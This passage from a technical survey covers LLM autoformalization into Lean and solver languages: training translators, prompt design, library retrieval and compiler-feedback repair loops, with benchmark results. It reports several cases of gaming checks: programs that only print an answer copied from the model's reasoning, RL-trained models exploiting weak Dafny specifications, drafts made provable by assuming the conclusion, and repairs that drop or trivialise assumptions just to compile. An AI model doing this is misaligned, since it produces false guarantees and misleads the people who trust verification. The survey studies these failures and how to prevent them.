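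Brunello and colleagues cite four studies in which a translation step and a solver beat direct prompting on multi-step logic. Three of them date from 2023, before reasoning models, so the direct prompting they tested was much weaker than it would be now. Newer evidence for formalizing is more mixed. In legal classification, *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares a model's direct answers, its answers after reasoning over its own formal version, and Z3's verdicts on that version. For several models, reasoning over the formal version was the most accurate. Writing the formulas helped these models even without the solver, but their conclusions did not always agree with Z3's, so the answers lacked the solver's guarantee. *ReaComp* (2026) reports that solvers built from a model's reasoning matched or beat leading models on hard tasks, without running a model on each task. This supports using solvers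 in general, but the tasks involved inferring rules or programs from examples, not translating problem statements.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from November 2026, examined 2,000 outputs from three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The models often both formalized the problem and tried to solve it. Although the prompt told them to leave the solving to the program, in 85% of cases their reasoning before the program tried out values for the unknowns, and in 77% of cases it contained a complete answer. The study examined how formalizers arrive at their programs, so it does not settle whether direct solving still works better than formalizing.

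Usually the program then computed the answer again, so the extra reasoning was wasted. But 9% of the programs copied all or part of the answer from the reasoning. The worst of them only printed it, in which case the solver guarantees nothing. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched for the answer were right. That 32% gives some measure of what formalizing adds, and it is modest. Of the same 84 programs, 37 printed exactly the same wrong answer as the reasoning, perhaps because both were based on the same misreading of the problem.

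Models did more of the solving themselves before writing Python than before writing Z3 or PDDL, probably because a Python program has to spell out the search. The best remedy was to replace the values in the problem with placeholders and give the program the actual values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving in the reasoning with no loss of accuracy, while a warning in the prompt removed only about a quarter.

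For a single small problem whose answer is easy to check, a strong reasoning model may as well answer directly. Formalizing is more useful when the same problem will return with new data, since one program can handle all of it, or when the user needs to know that no solution exists. If a solver returns `unsat` for a scheduling problem, no schedule satisfies the constraints as written, whereas merely failing to find a schedule shows little. A proof that Lean's kernel can check requires a formal statement.

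### Training a specialised translator

The model can be a general one with a suitable prompt, or a smaller one trained only to translate. Training needs pairs of English and formal text, and people have written few of them. *Informalizing* a library produces more. A language model describes each formal statement in English, and the translator is then trained with the English as input and the Lean as output. Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban did something similar in 2018 with rule-based software. The formal half of each pair is sure to compile because it comes from the library, so errors can only enter on the English side, where a clumsy sentence does less harm.

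Library statements rarely mention shops or schools, though, and a translator also has to understand such stories. In the donut problem, a dozen costs $7.49 and the customer needs at least 550 donuts. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialised translator, charged $7.49 for each donut. Wu, Huang and colleagues concluded that a translator needs both knowledge of Lean, which Claude 4 lacked in its attempt, and the ability to reason about the text. They trained StepFun-Formalizer in three steps:

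1. For knowledge of Lean, they collected about 256,000 competition and school problems in English and had Kimina-Autoformalizer write 16 Lean versions of each. They kept versions that compiled, chose one from the largest group of equivalent versions, and had another model discard trivial or contradictory ones. That left about 183,000 pairs.
2. For reasoning, they took 5,800 problems that already had a trusted formal version, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out the steps from the English to the Lean. A template told it to restate the problem, list the mathematical objects in it and find the Lean counterpart of each.
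3. Then came *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces drafts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A draft earned 1 if Lean could derive it from the trusted version and the trusted version from it, using only a restricted automatic search, and 0 otherwise. This equivalence test is called BEq.

When the researchers used reasoning that Claude 4 produced without the template from the second step, the smaller version of their model scored 21.8% instead of 25.1% on one benchmark. Claude had focused on solving the problems, a tendency that Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues later measured in other models.

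The BEq reward is strict, but it works only for problems that already have a trusted formal version. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Mathesis*, used a reward that doesn't require one. They trained Kimina-Autoformalizer further, giving each draft one point if Lean accepted it and another if a language model judged that it kept the meaning. This let them train on about 32,000 problems. But a draft that compiles and has the wrong meaning still gets half the reward, and the language model can mistakenly judge it correct.

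In a second stage, they passed drafts that met both conditions to a theorem prover and trained the translator to prefer the ones it could prove. This favours statements in a convenient form, but it could also favour statements that are too easy. Yu and colleagues show a draft that lists the desired conclusion among its assumptions, which makes it provable but worthless. The checks before the prover are meant to catch such drafts. Tan had a similar problem when training models to write verified Dafny programs. The share of programs that passed the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications.

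### How specialised translators score

The usual measure is BEq@1, the share of problems for which a single draft passes the equivalence test against a trusted formal version. Wu, Huang and colleagues report these figures, in per cent, for the larger StepFun-Formalizer and several rivals:

| Model | FormalMATH-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun-Formalizer (32B) | 40.5 | 26.7 | 6.9 |
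| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 35.1 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| Herald | 13.6 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 22.6 | 24.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude 4 with thinking | 20.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

StepFun-Formalizer has a large lead only on FormalMATH-Lite, and most of the problems in its reasoning data come from the same collection as that benchmark. On ProverBench, it leads o3-pro by two points, or three to four of the 174 problems. The general models lead on CombiBench, which has combinatorics problems with longer descriptions. All the scores are probably too low, because the restricted search misses some equivalent statements.

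Mathesis had a clearer advantage on its own benchmark of 495 proof problems from Chinese university entrance exams. It produced an acceptable translation for 50% of them with one attempt and 71% with six, against 21% and 49% for Kimina-Autoformalizer. A language-model judge decided what was acceptable, so these percentages are not comparable with BEq scores. Provers also solved 33% to 49% more of the exam problems when they worked from Mathesis's translations instead of Kimina's.

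These rankings did not hold when Zhang and colleagues tested specialised and general models on 227 university-level mathematics statements from textbooks. They accepted a draft if it compiled and two language-model judges both found it faithful. They accepted 10.1% of Herald's drafts, 12.4% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's and 13.8% of StepFun-Formalizer's (the last two on 217 of the statements). GPT-5.2, with one attempt and no tools, reached 19.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.6%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also the judges, but Sonnet, which scored highest, was not a judge.

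Kimina's drafts compiled more often than GPT-5.2's, about 34% of the time against 24%, but Kimina did worse at preserving meaning. A further review attributed nearly all of its rejected drafts to real translation errors. Training data is probably part of the reason, since Kimina-Autoformalizer and StepFun-Formalizer were trained mostly on competition and school problems, while the test covers topology, algebra and analysis. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Herald was trained mainly on Mathlib statements described in English and did no better. All three are also far smaller than the general models, so they take less compute to run.

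A specialised model also didn't help much as an assistant. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 call Herald for a first draft, the share of accepted translations changed by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. General models have since moved much further ahead. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83.3% on the same statements, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. A small translator still makes sense for someone who needs hundreds of thousands of translations to train a prover, or who cannot send the text to an outside company.

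## Writing the prompt: worked examples, definitions and context

Apart from what it picked up in training, a model has only the prompt to go on. A bare request for a Lean version sometimes works, but most autoformalization prompts add rules, known traps, definitions, solved examples or part of an existing Lean file. This one, written for illustration, has everything except the file:

```
Translate the problem into one Lean 4 theorem. Mathlib is imported.

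A prompt for translating problems into Lean can include a few rules for the model. Under these rules, the model states the claim and ends with `:= by sorry` instead of proving it. It keeps every condition in the problem, adds none, and uses only names from Mathlib or the prompt. It uses ℝ for fractions and ℤ for differences, because in ℕ, 1 / 2 = 0 and 2 - 5 = 0.

Definition
IsLinearMap ℝ f : f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(c·x) = c·f(x)

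Example
Problem: A line passes through (7, 4) and (6, 3). Where does it
cross the x-axis? Answer: x = 3.
theorem line (a b : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h0 : ∀ x, f x = a * x + b)
    (h1 : f 7 = 4) (h2 : f 6 = 3) : f 3 = 0 := by sorry

Problem: f is a linear function and f(6) - f(2) = 12.
Find f(12) - f(2). Answer: 30.
```

A correct reply would be:

```
theorem linear_diff (a b : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h0 : ∀ x, f x = a * x + b)
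    (h1 : f 6 - f 2 = 12) : f 12 - f 2 = 30 := by sorry
```

`ℝ → ℝ` is the type of functions from real numbers to real numbers. The definition in the prompt is there to prevent a mistake that would still compile. In school, f(x) = 3x + 1 is a linear function, but Mathlib's `IsLinearMap` excludes it because its two equations force f(0) to be 0. A draft that used `IsLinearMap` would be true and easy to prove but would cover only lines through the origin.

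The rule against proving is there because Lean reports an error for a theorem whose proof fails, even if its statement is good. The ban on new names addresses a very common mistake. The prompt for *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, lists invented lemma names among the three mistakes behind most of the system's failures, along with wrong types and formalizing "the gloss instead of the notion". A gloss is a short explanation next to a term. For example, if a text mentions a compact set and adds that every open cover of it has a finite subcover, the draft should use Mathlib's `IsCompact` and not spell out the covers in new formulas.

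Prompts can also be much shorter. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) uses a one-paragraph prompt that tells the model to write a single theorem ending in `sorry`, with no comments or explanations. The model had trained on the same prompt, so it needed little guidance. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses minimal prompts to measure what models can do without handcrafted help. The same model can therefore get different results in two evaluations because one prompt gives it more help.

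### The prompts of 2022

Wu and colleagues gave Codex and PaLM a prompt with no rules, so the examples had to convey the whole task. The line "Translate the natural language version to an Isabelle version:" followed every problem, whether solved or new, and the model continued from there. The researchers added the answer to each question in the form "The final answer is 30." For their case studies, they picked two examples at random, didn't tune the prompt, and used greedy decoding (temperature 0).

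With two examples in the prompt, only the largest PaLM model solved the problem about rows of girls. A smaller version, with 64 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), assumed `(girls / 8) + 7 = girls` and concluded that there were 3 girls.

The linear-function problem in the prompt above comes from the same study. Codex first wrote `linear f`, a name that Wu and colleagues think it made up. They then added a third example, the one about the line and the x-axis, which writes the line as f(x) = ax + b. With this example in the prompt, Codex wrote the linear function the same way and translated the problem correctly, although the example does not contain the phrase "linear function".

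After this result, they then used ten examples per subject in the prompt, drawn from the human-written versions in miniF2F, and checked Codex's translations of 150 competition problems by hand. Of these, 38 (25.3%) were perfect, and the table counts the faults in the rest. The columns add up to more than 50 because one translation can have several faults.

| Fault | Algebra | Number theory | Intermediate algebra |
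|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect) | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Concept not matched to its formal definition | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Function applied wrongly | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| Assumption missing or inconsistent | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Source text incomplete or unclear | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| Syntax or type error | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Definition missing in Isabelle | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Other | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Codex's most common fault was failing to match a phrase to Isabelle's name for it. For example, it often did not translate "the greatest possible value" as `Greatest` or `Max`, and it wrote factorials as `!n` instead of Isabelle's `fact n`. A short list of definitions in the prompt might have prevented many of these faults.

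The 25.3% is probably slightly too high, because at least two of the translations that the paper prints as perfect are wrong. The first should state that two friends walk 5 units from their meeting point to a third friend's home. In the formal version, the distances from their own homes to that friend's home add up to 5, when the actual sum is about 34. The second assumes that a natural number equals 10¹⁰⁰/7. No power of ten is divisible by 7, so the assumption can never hold and the statement is vacuous.

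Some of the human-written examples in the prompts were faulty too. One problem asks for f(f(f(f(4)))), which is 1, but its formal version states that f(4) = −1. Another asks for the inverse of 24 modulo 121, but its formal version assumes that *every* integer is such an inverse, which makes it vacuous. A third asks for a two-digit m and concludes that m = 43. Its formal version is false because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so m = 11 also meets the conditions. Anyone who puts examples in a prompt should check them first, since the model may copy their mistakes as well as their notation.

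### Choosing examples, and whether they still help

The line example worked because it was close to the problem. A program can search a store of solved translations for close examples. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then adds the examples nearest to the new problem to the prompt. In the linear-function case, the helpful example was about points and an x-intercept, so this search could easily rank it below an example that mentioned linear functions but handled them differently. In an evaluation, the store must exclude the test problems and close variants of them, or the prompt may contain the answer.

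Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, measured the effect of examples on material from 103 graduate textbooks, using OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. A draft counted as correct if it compiled and a specialised model judged it faithful. The table gives the percentage of correct drafts for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

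| Prompt | Definitions | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Random examples from a collection of translated problems | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| More detailed instructions | 15.3 | 7.5 |
| Graduate-level examples in place of the random ones | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| The preceding passage of the textbook | 15.2 | 6.9 |

Examples doubled the score on definitions but barely raised it on statements (theorems, exercises and the textbooks' own examples). Better-matched examples added only 0.3 points on statements, because more drafts compiled (21.7%, up from 17.1%) but a smaller share of those were faithful (35.9%, down from 43.9%). The examples seem to have helped the model write valid Lean more than they helped it interpret the mathematics.

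The gpt-oss models date from 2025. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether examples still help them. The effect may be smaller, because Codex needed examples even to find out what the task was, whereas current models follow instructions. Examples probably still matter for languages that are rare in training data, such as the game logic in which GPT-4o solved no physics problems without them.

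*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures how many examples a description can replace in a much simpler task than autoformalization, predicting numbers from a hidden linear rule with five unknown coefficients. For an ideal predictor, a precise and reliable description of the coefficients replaces about 106 examples. If one description in ten concerns a different rule, a description given without examples replaces fewer than five, however precise it is. Adding examples restores most of the lost value, because they show whether the description applies. In the paper's experiments, language models made good use of precise descriptions mainly when they could reason before answering. If this carries over to translation, a reasoning model with clear rules needs few examples, and one or two may be enough to confirm that it has understood the rules.

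### The surrounding file

Research mathematics poses a difficulty that no general example can solve. Suppose a Lean project contains these lines:

```
open scoped Pointwise
variable {G : Type*} [AddCommGroup G] [DecidableEq G]
def doubling (A : Finset G) : ℚ := ((A + A).card : ℚ) / A.card
```

The file fixes a commutative group G and defines the doubling of a finite set A as the number of different sums of two elements of A, divided by the number of elements in A. The next result in the paper is that a set with doubling 1 is a shifted copy of a subgroup. Without the file, a model has no way to determine that the project has a function called `doubling`, that it counts sums rather than differences, or that G is commutative.

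Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues measured how much this matters in a 2024 paper, *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, published in 2025 as *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*. Their benchmark, RLM25, contains 619 statements from six Lean projects, each with the Lean version that the project's members wrote. All six projects became public around or after the end of the models' training data, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them. The scores are percentages from BEq+, an extension of the BEq test with more proof strategies. BEq+ still misses many correct drafts, so the true rates are higher, but the comparison between prompts is useful.

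| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 solved examples, no file | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Preceding file, complete | 20.6 | 22.2 | 18.7 |
| Preceding file without proofs | 24.6 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| Preceding file without proofs and theorems | 17.2 | 13.8 | 6.6 |

Removing the proofs improved every model's score, by 4 points for GPT-4o and by about 2 for the smaller models. Proofs take up much of a Lean file and help little in writing the next statement. Removing the theorem statements as well lowered GPT-4o's score by 7 points, Llemma's by 10 and Llama's by 14. Poiroux and colleagues suggest that earlier theorems serve as examples written in the project's own notation. That would explain why the weaker models depended on them most. The remaining context, mainly definitions, variables and notation, still raised GPT-4o's score from 1.5% to 17.2%.

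The jump from 1.5% to 24.6% shows that the prompt with 12 examples alone left out facts that the translation required. Examples may still help, since no prompt in the table combined them with the file. With the file, Llemma, a model with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but newer work keeps the same set-up. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), for example, trains a translator on the project file up to the target, together with the passage from the paper.

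Unlike in these results, extra context made the drafts slightly worse in the last row of the *MathAtlas* table. But that context was about 500 tokens of English from the textbook. Such text may explain what a symbol means, but it does not give the names of formal definitions, which may not exist in Lean at all. A textbook can also fix an assumption many pages before the theorem that relies on it. The prompt checklist in *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize large bodies of mathematical literature, therefore requires the model to recover every assumption still in force, even if the text near the target does not repeat it. The model must also recover the objects that the source defined earlier, because a draft that replaces a particular map with an arbitrary one states a different theorem.

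Too much context can cause problems, even when it is relevant. According to *M2F* (2026), a system that translates whole documents, too little context leads to missing assumptions and wrong types, while too much makes the model more likely to rewrite code that it should leave alone. M2F's prompts contain only what the current step needs.

### Looking up library definitions

Mathlib is too large to fit in a prompt, so a program has to select the relevant parts. The usual method is the nearest-text search used for examples, applied to descriptions of Mathlib's definitions and theorems. One search per problem may not be enough, because a sentence can involve several concepts. *DRIFT* (2025) splits the statement into simpler queries, retrieves definitions for each, and adds theorems that show how to use them. *MathForm* (2026) has the model plan the search. The prompt includes the results so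 far and instructs the model to write up to three new queries, or none if nothing essential is missing.

*TheoremGraph* (2026) reports a small test of whether such searches help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated English descriptions of 24 theorems that were new in one version of Mathlib. The search covered only the previous version, so it could not return the answers. The model could have Lean check its drafts up to three times. It got 5 of the 24 right with the description alone, 8 with retrieved library statements, 6 with a tool for searching the library itself, and 8 with both. The retrieved statements also cut the model's output from 52,000 tokens to 14,000.

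Three more correct answers out of 24 could be luck. The search also missed most of the library items that the formal statements used, with only about a sixth appearing in its 15 best results. The model failed on the same ten or so theorems in every condition, perhaps because the English descriptions, which another model had written from the Lean, did not fully determine the statement. The gap between compiling and being correct is much clearer in this test than the benefit of retrieval. Without retrieval, 22 of the 24 drafts compiled but only 5 were correct.

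### Vocabulary first, translation second

A staged prompt has the model choose a vocabulary first and translate with it afterwards, the two steps that Brunello and colleagues separate. For the sentences about students and exams in the previous section, the first request would ask only for the vocabulary:

```
Student(x)    x is a student
Exam(y)       y is an exam
Passed(x, y)  x passed y
ada           the person named Ada
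```

The next request contains this list and asks for formulas that use only these symbols. Brunello and colleagues stress the column on the right, which gives each symbol's meaning. A formula is just as valid if `Passed` is renamed `R`, so without stated meanings nobody can tell whether the translation is faithful. Some tasks also need background rules. If a text is about cubes and tetrahedra, a solver will accept an object that is both unless a rule forbids it.

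Splitting the work lets a person correct the vocabulary before it affects every formula. If a company already has a vocabulary for its contracts or machines, the model can skip the first stage. But Brunello and colleagues found no study that evaluates the quality of the vocabularies models write, only studies that score the final formulas.

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, compared two prompts for writing TLA+, a language for describing systems of many cooperating computers. They ran 25 open-weight models on 26 descriptions. One prompt contained three solved examples, and the other added messages that led the model through the header, the variables, the operators and the properties that must hold over time. The parser accepted about a quarter of the drafts with either prompt (26.6% with examples alone, 24.9% with the added messages).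 The next test used a program that explores every state a small version of the system can reach. Of the drafts written with the added messages, 8.6% passed this test, while none written with examples alone did.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. The researchers attribute the zero to errors such as missing modules and conflicting directories, and a directory conflict sounds like a fault in the test set-up rather than the draft. Passing also shows only that the system behaves consistently with its stated properties, which may differ from those in the English text.

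### How much the description says

The prompt also includes the wording of the problem, which the user often controls. Bortolotti and colleagues gave open models two descriptions of each task in their benchmark, one more detailed than the other. They scored each formula the models wrote with *F1*, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. *Precision* is the share of the cases allowed by the model's formula that the correct formula also allows. *Recall* is the share of the cases allowed by the correct formula that the model's formula also allows.

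The traffic-light rule is that if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward. Its three facts can be true or false in eight combinations, and the rule excludes only one: green light, clear road, car standing still. A draft that omits the road condition, "if the light is green, the car moves forward", also excludes a car standing still at a green light when the road is blocked. The draft allows no wrong combinations, so its precision is 1, but it allows only six of the seven right ones, so its recall is 6/7. Its F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92. A draft can therefore have a high F1 and still contain a serious error, in this case a rule that sends a car into a blocked road.

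Detailed descriptions raised the mean F1 from 0.330 to 0.455, with precision rising from 0.357 to 0.478 and recall from 0.464 to 0.532. Syntax errors rose slightly, from 25.3% to 28.9%, so the gain came from output that better matched the intended meaning, not from fewer syntax errors. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean F1 on the same benchmark by less, from 0.437 to 0.472.

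These averages include weak models. With a detailed description, step-by-step reasoning and CPMpy as the output format, gpt-oss-120b produced a formula exactly equivalent to the expert's on 16 of 18 tasks. The researchers had also supplied the variables and their meanings, so the models did not have to choose their own. A detailed description, like the rewritten physics problems of Kabra and colleagues, moves part of the translation from the model to the person who writes the text. That person has to know which details matter, and working that out may be much of the work of writing the formula.

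Even rewording a problem can change the result. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, reworded undergraduate and Olympiad problems by fixed rules that kept their meaning, then gave both versions to four frontier models and three specialised translators. The outputs often differed, mostly because a model's Lean compiled for one wording but not the other.

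## Repairing a draft with parser and compiler errors

When a draft fails to compile, the checker returns an error message, and a language model can often correct the draft from it. Many translation systems build this into a loop like the one that Kabra and colleagues used for the physics problems:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The parser or compiler checks it. If the draft passes, the loop ends.
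3. Otherwise, a program turns the checker's output into a short message.
4. The model receives the problem again, with its failed drafts and the message for each, and writes a new draft.
5. The new draft goes back to step 2, unless the model has used up a fixed number of rounds.

Past attempts are included so that the model does not repeat a mistake or undo an earlier correction. Kabra and colleagues allowed three rounds of repair and Amonkar and colleagues five, but later rounds may add little. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had language models write Lean specifications for 3,109 programming exercises, with up to 18 rounds of repair for each part. On the first attempt, 34.8% of the exercises passed every check, and 97.7% passed in the end, most of them after at most two rounds. The checks included test cases and language-model judges as well as the compiler.

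A useful message gives the place of the error, the offending text and what is wrong with it. One early mistake can cause several later errors, so the first error is usually the one to fix. Some systems also provide hints for fixing the error. *SITA* (2025), which applies general theorems to particular cases, uses the error message to search a store of past errors and their corrections. If the error is an undefined name, the system also suggests similar names from Lean's libraries.

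The message should also keep the model from rewriting correct parts of the draft. The repair prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) marks the lines that triggered the error and tells the model to fix only the problems listed in the feedback. Wang, Yuan and colleagues enforce this with a program that lets the model change only the faulty block of the file, so that a repair cannot weaken an accepted specification to make the tests pass.

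Compiling thousands of drafts in Lean takes a long time, so *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) screens out drafts with missing libraries or unmatched brackets before compiling the rest. It also compiles many drafts in one file and uses the line numbers to match each error to its draft.

### One repair in Lean

Suppose the text says that every nonconstant polynomial with complex coefficients has a root, and the model writes:

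```
theorem has_root (p : Polynomial ℂ) (hp : ¬ p.IsConstant) :
    ∃ z : ℂ, p.eval z = 0 := by sorry
```

The grammar is correct, and `p.eval z` is Mathlib's way of writing the value of p at z. But Mathlib has no definition called `Polynomial.IsConstant`, so the draft doesn't compile. The message to the model could be:

```
Line 1, at "p.IsConstant": there is no Polynomial.IsConstant.
Related definition: Polynomial.natDegree (the degree, as a natural number)
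```

The model then replaces the assumption:

```
theorem has_root (p : Polynomial ℂ) (hp : p.natDegree ≠ 0) :
    ∃ z : ℂ, p.eval z = 0 := by sorry
```

In Mathlib, `natDegree` is 0 for constant polynomials, including the zero polynomial, and for no others, so the new assumption matches the text exactly. GPT-5.2 made this correction to a statement from a complex analysis textbook, in a run that Zhang and colleagues logged. It wrote a file, compiled it, looked up `Polynomial.IsConstant` and three other names, rewrote the theorem with `natDegree` and compiled again.

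Other edits would also have made the statement compile. If the model deletes the assumption, the theorem becomes the false statement that every polynomial has a root, and the constant 1 is a counterexample. The same counterexample applies if the model writes `p ≠ 0` instead. The model could also add its own definition of `IsConstant` that counts every polynomial as constant. No polynomial would then satisfy the assumption, so the theorem would be vacuous.

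### Eight combinations of tools

Zhang and colleagues measured both effects of repair, the drafts it rescues and the wrong ones it lets through. They gave GPT-5.2 the 227 textbook statements from their comparison of translators, and switched three tools on or off:

- Drafting: the model can ask Herald, the specialised translator, for a first version.
- Search: the model can look up a name in Mathlib, see its type and definition, and search the web.
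- Feedback: the model can compile its file and read the errors.

This gives eight combinations, and the model attempted every statement under each. A run ended when Lean accepted the file, when the model declared itself finished, or after 24 steps. With feedback on, the model could not declare itself finished if its latest check had failed. Faithfulness was judged by the same test as in the comparison of translators, which required at least 9 out of 10 from each language-model judge. The test's verdicts matched the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 sampled cases. The table gives counts out of 227 statements.

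| Other tools | Compile, no feedback | Faithful, no feedback | Compile, feedback | Faithful, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 203 | 127 |
| Drafting | 65 | 56 | 207 | 122 |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 189 | 132 |
| Drafting and search | 121 | 84 | 198 | 131 |

Feedback alone nearly quadrupled the number of compiling translations, from 54 to 203, and nearly tripled the number of faithful ones, from 45 to 127. To separate the effect of feedback from that of the other tools, Zhang and colleagues computed its *main effect*:

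Δ = ¼ · Σ [m(t, 1, s) − m(t, 0, s)]

Here m is the result being measured, such as the number of compiling translations. The three entries in brackets show whether drafting, feedback and search are on (1) or off (0). The sum runs over the four combinations of drafting (t) and search (s), which are the four rows of the table. For compilation, the four differences are 149, 142, 80 and 77, which average to 112 statements, or 49.3 percentage points. For faithfulness, they are 82, 66, 52 and 47, which average to 27.2 percentage points.

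Feedback raised the compilation rate by 49.3 percentage points but the faithfulness rate by only 27.2. The other 22.1 points, nearly half of the compilation gain, come from translations that compile but that the judges did not accept.

Search raised faithfulness by an average of 8.5 points. The gain was 13.9 points without feedback and 3.1 with it, and the latter is within the margin of error. The two tools overlap, since an error about an unknown name gives the model part of what a lookup would have given it. With feedback on, search still reduced the number of translations that compiled but were not faithful from 76 to 57, or from 85 to 67 when the model also had the drafting tool.

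With all three tools, GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%) and 131 that were also judged faithful (57.7%), a gap of 29.5 points. Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but were judged unfaithful. A majority of reviewers found real errors in 54 and considered the other 13 faithful, so the judges were sometimes too strict, but mistranslations account for about 24 points of the gap. Without any tools, the gap was 4 points, because GPT-5.2 seldom wrote valid Lean on the first attempt and most of the translations that did compile were faithful.

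The gap also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same three tools translated 64.8% of the statements faithfully, with a gap of 11 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated 63.9% faithfully, with a gap of 26.9 points. About 95% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write for these statements compile at the first attempt, so a compiler loop has little to repair.

The totals don't show how many individual statements changed. When GPT-5.2 received only feedback, 90 statements became faithful and 8 stopped being faithful. When search was added to feedback, another 30 became faithful and 25 stopped being faithful. Many of these changes are probably due to chance. Across the eight combinations, GPT-5.2 translated 175 of the statements faithfully at least once, but only 27 every time.

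### How a draft that compiles can lose its meaning

Lean accepts any statement that compiles, so the repair loop ends with the first draft that does, even if it misstates the problem. Zhang and colleagues' prompt asked GPT-5.2 to check the meaning before finishing, but the program did not enforce this. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sage* that models with only compiler feedback often get a draft to compile by dropping assumptions or making them trivial.

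One of the 54 confirmed errors concerns groups of matrices. The textbook asks for a proof that a nonempty set G of real n×n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. GPT-5.2's version was essentially this:

```
theorem one_mem {n : ℕ} (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by sorry
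```

It looks like a word-for-word translation, but it is false. Some matrices, called singular, have no inverse. On paper, "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in G has one. In Lean, a function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib needs a convention for the inverse of a singular matrix, and it uses the zero matrix. Now let G contain only the zero matrix. The product of the zero matrix with itself is zero, and its inverse is zero by convention. This G satisfies every assumption but does not contain the identity (for n of at least 1). The draft needed one more line:

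```
    (hunit : ∀ A ∈ G, IsUnit A)
```

`IsUnit A` means that A really has an inverse. The error is easy to miss. One human reviewer and Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10, while the other two reviewers gave it 5 and 2.

Another confirmed error comes from a theorem about when a complex function g has a logarithm. One condition is that g turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without passing through 0. GPT-5.2's version requires only that, for every loop in the domain, *some* loop at the corresponding point can shrink. A loop that stays at that point always meets this requirement, so the condition always holds and the theorem becomes false. A correct Lean statement has to construct the image of the loop under g, which requires a proof that g is continuous there. That extra work may be why the draft left the image out.

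An error of this kind may be in the first draft or may enter during a repair.

### Do long runs cause errors?

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the runs by length. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a faithful translation. The column without feedback covers runs in which the model had drafting, search or both.

| Steps in the run | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 82.9% | 34.5% |
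| 3–5 | 68.3% | 38.5% |
| 6–9 | 62.8% | 29.1% |
| 10–12 | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| 13–18 | 42.0% | 28.8% |
| 19–24 | 11.5% | 18.9% |

Part of the last drop comes from runs that never compiled. Of the 908 runs with feedback, 111 ended without a draft that compiled. Most of these probably ran to the limit, because the model could not finish while its latest check had failed. If all of them did, only 46 of the 157 longest runs compiled, and the 18 faithful translations would be 39% of those 46, about the same as for runs of 13 to 18 steps.

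That still leaves a fall from 83% to about 40% among drafts that compiled. One explanation is that repeated repair damages the drafts, since each new one is another chance to lose a condition. The other is that harder statements lead to longer runs. Lean rejects more drafts when Mathlib lacks a concept or defines it in an unexpected way, and such statements are also harder to translate faithfully. The column without feedback gives some support to the second explanation. Those runs had no compiler errors to repair, and the longest also did worse, though the decline is much smaller and less regular.

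To settle this, someone would have to grade the meaning of every draft and see whether correct drafts turn into wrong ones, but the judges graded only the final drafts. Either way, a long run of repairs is a good reason for a person to read the translation.

### Adding a check of meaning to the loop

If compiler errors alone pull drafts towards text that merely compiles, the obvious remedy is to give feedback on meaning as well. Hirtz and colleagues do this in their system, Sage, with a second model that compares each draft with the English and lists missing, wrong and added conditions. The repairing model receives this list together with Lean's errors, and the loop ends only when the draft compiles and passes the comparison. Within four attempts, Sage translated 73.3% of 300 competition problems into Lean that compiled and that a language-model judge accepted, against 42.0% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2,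 a translator trained for the task. Sage also splits the drafting into four stages, so the critique may account for only part of the difference.

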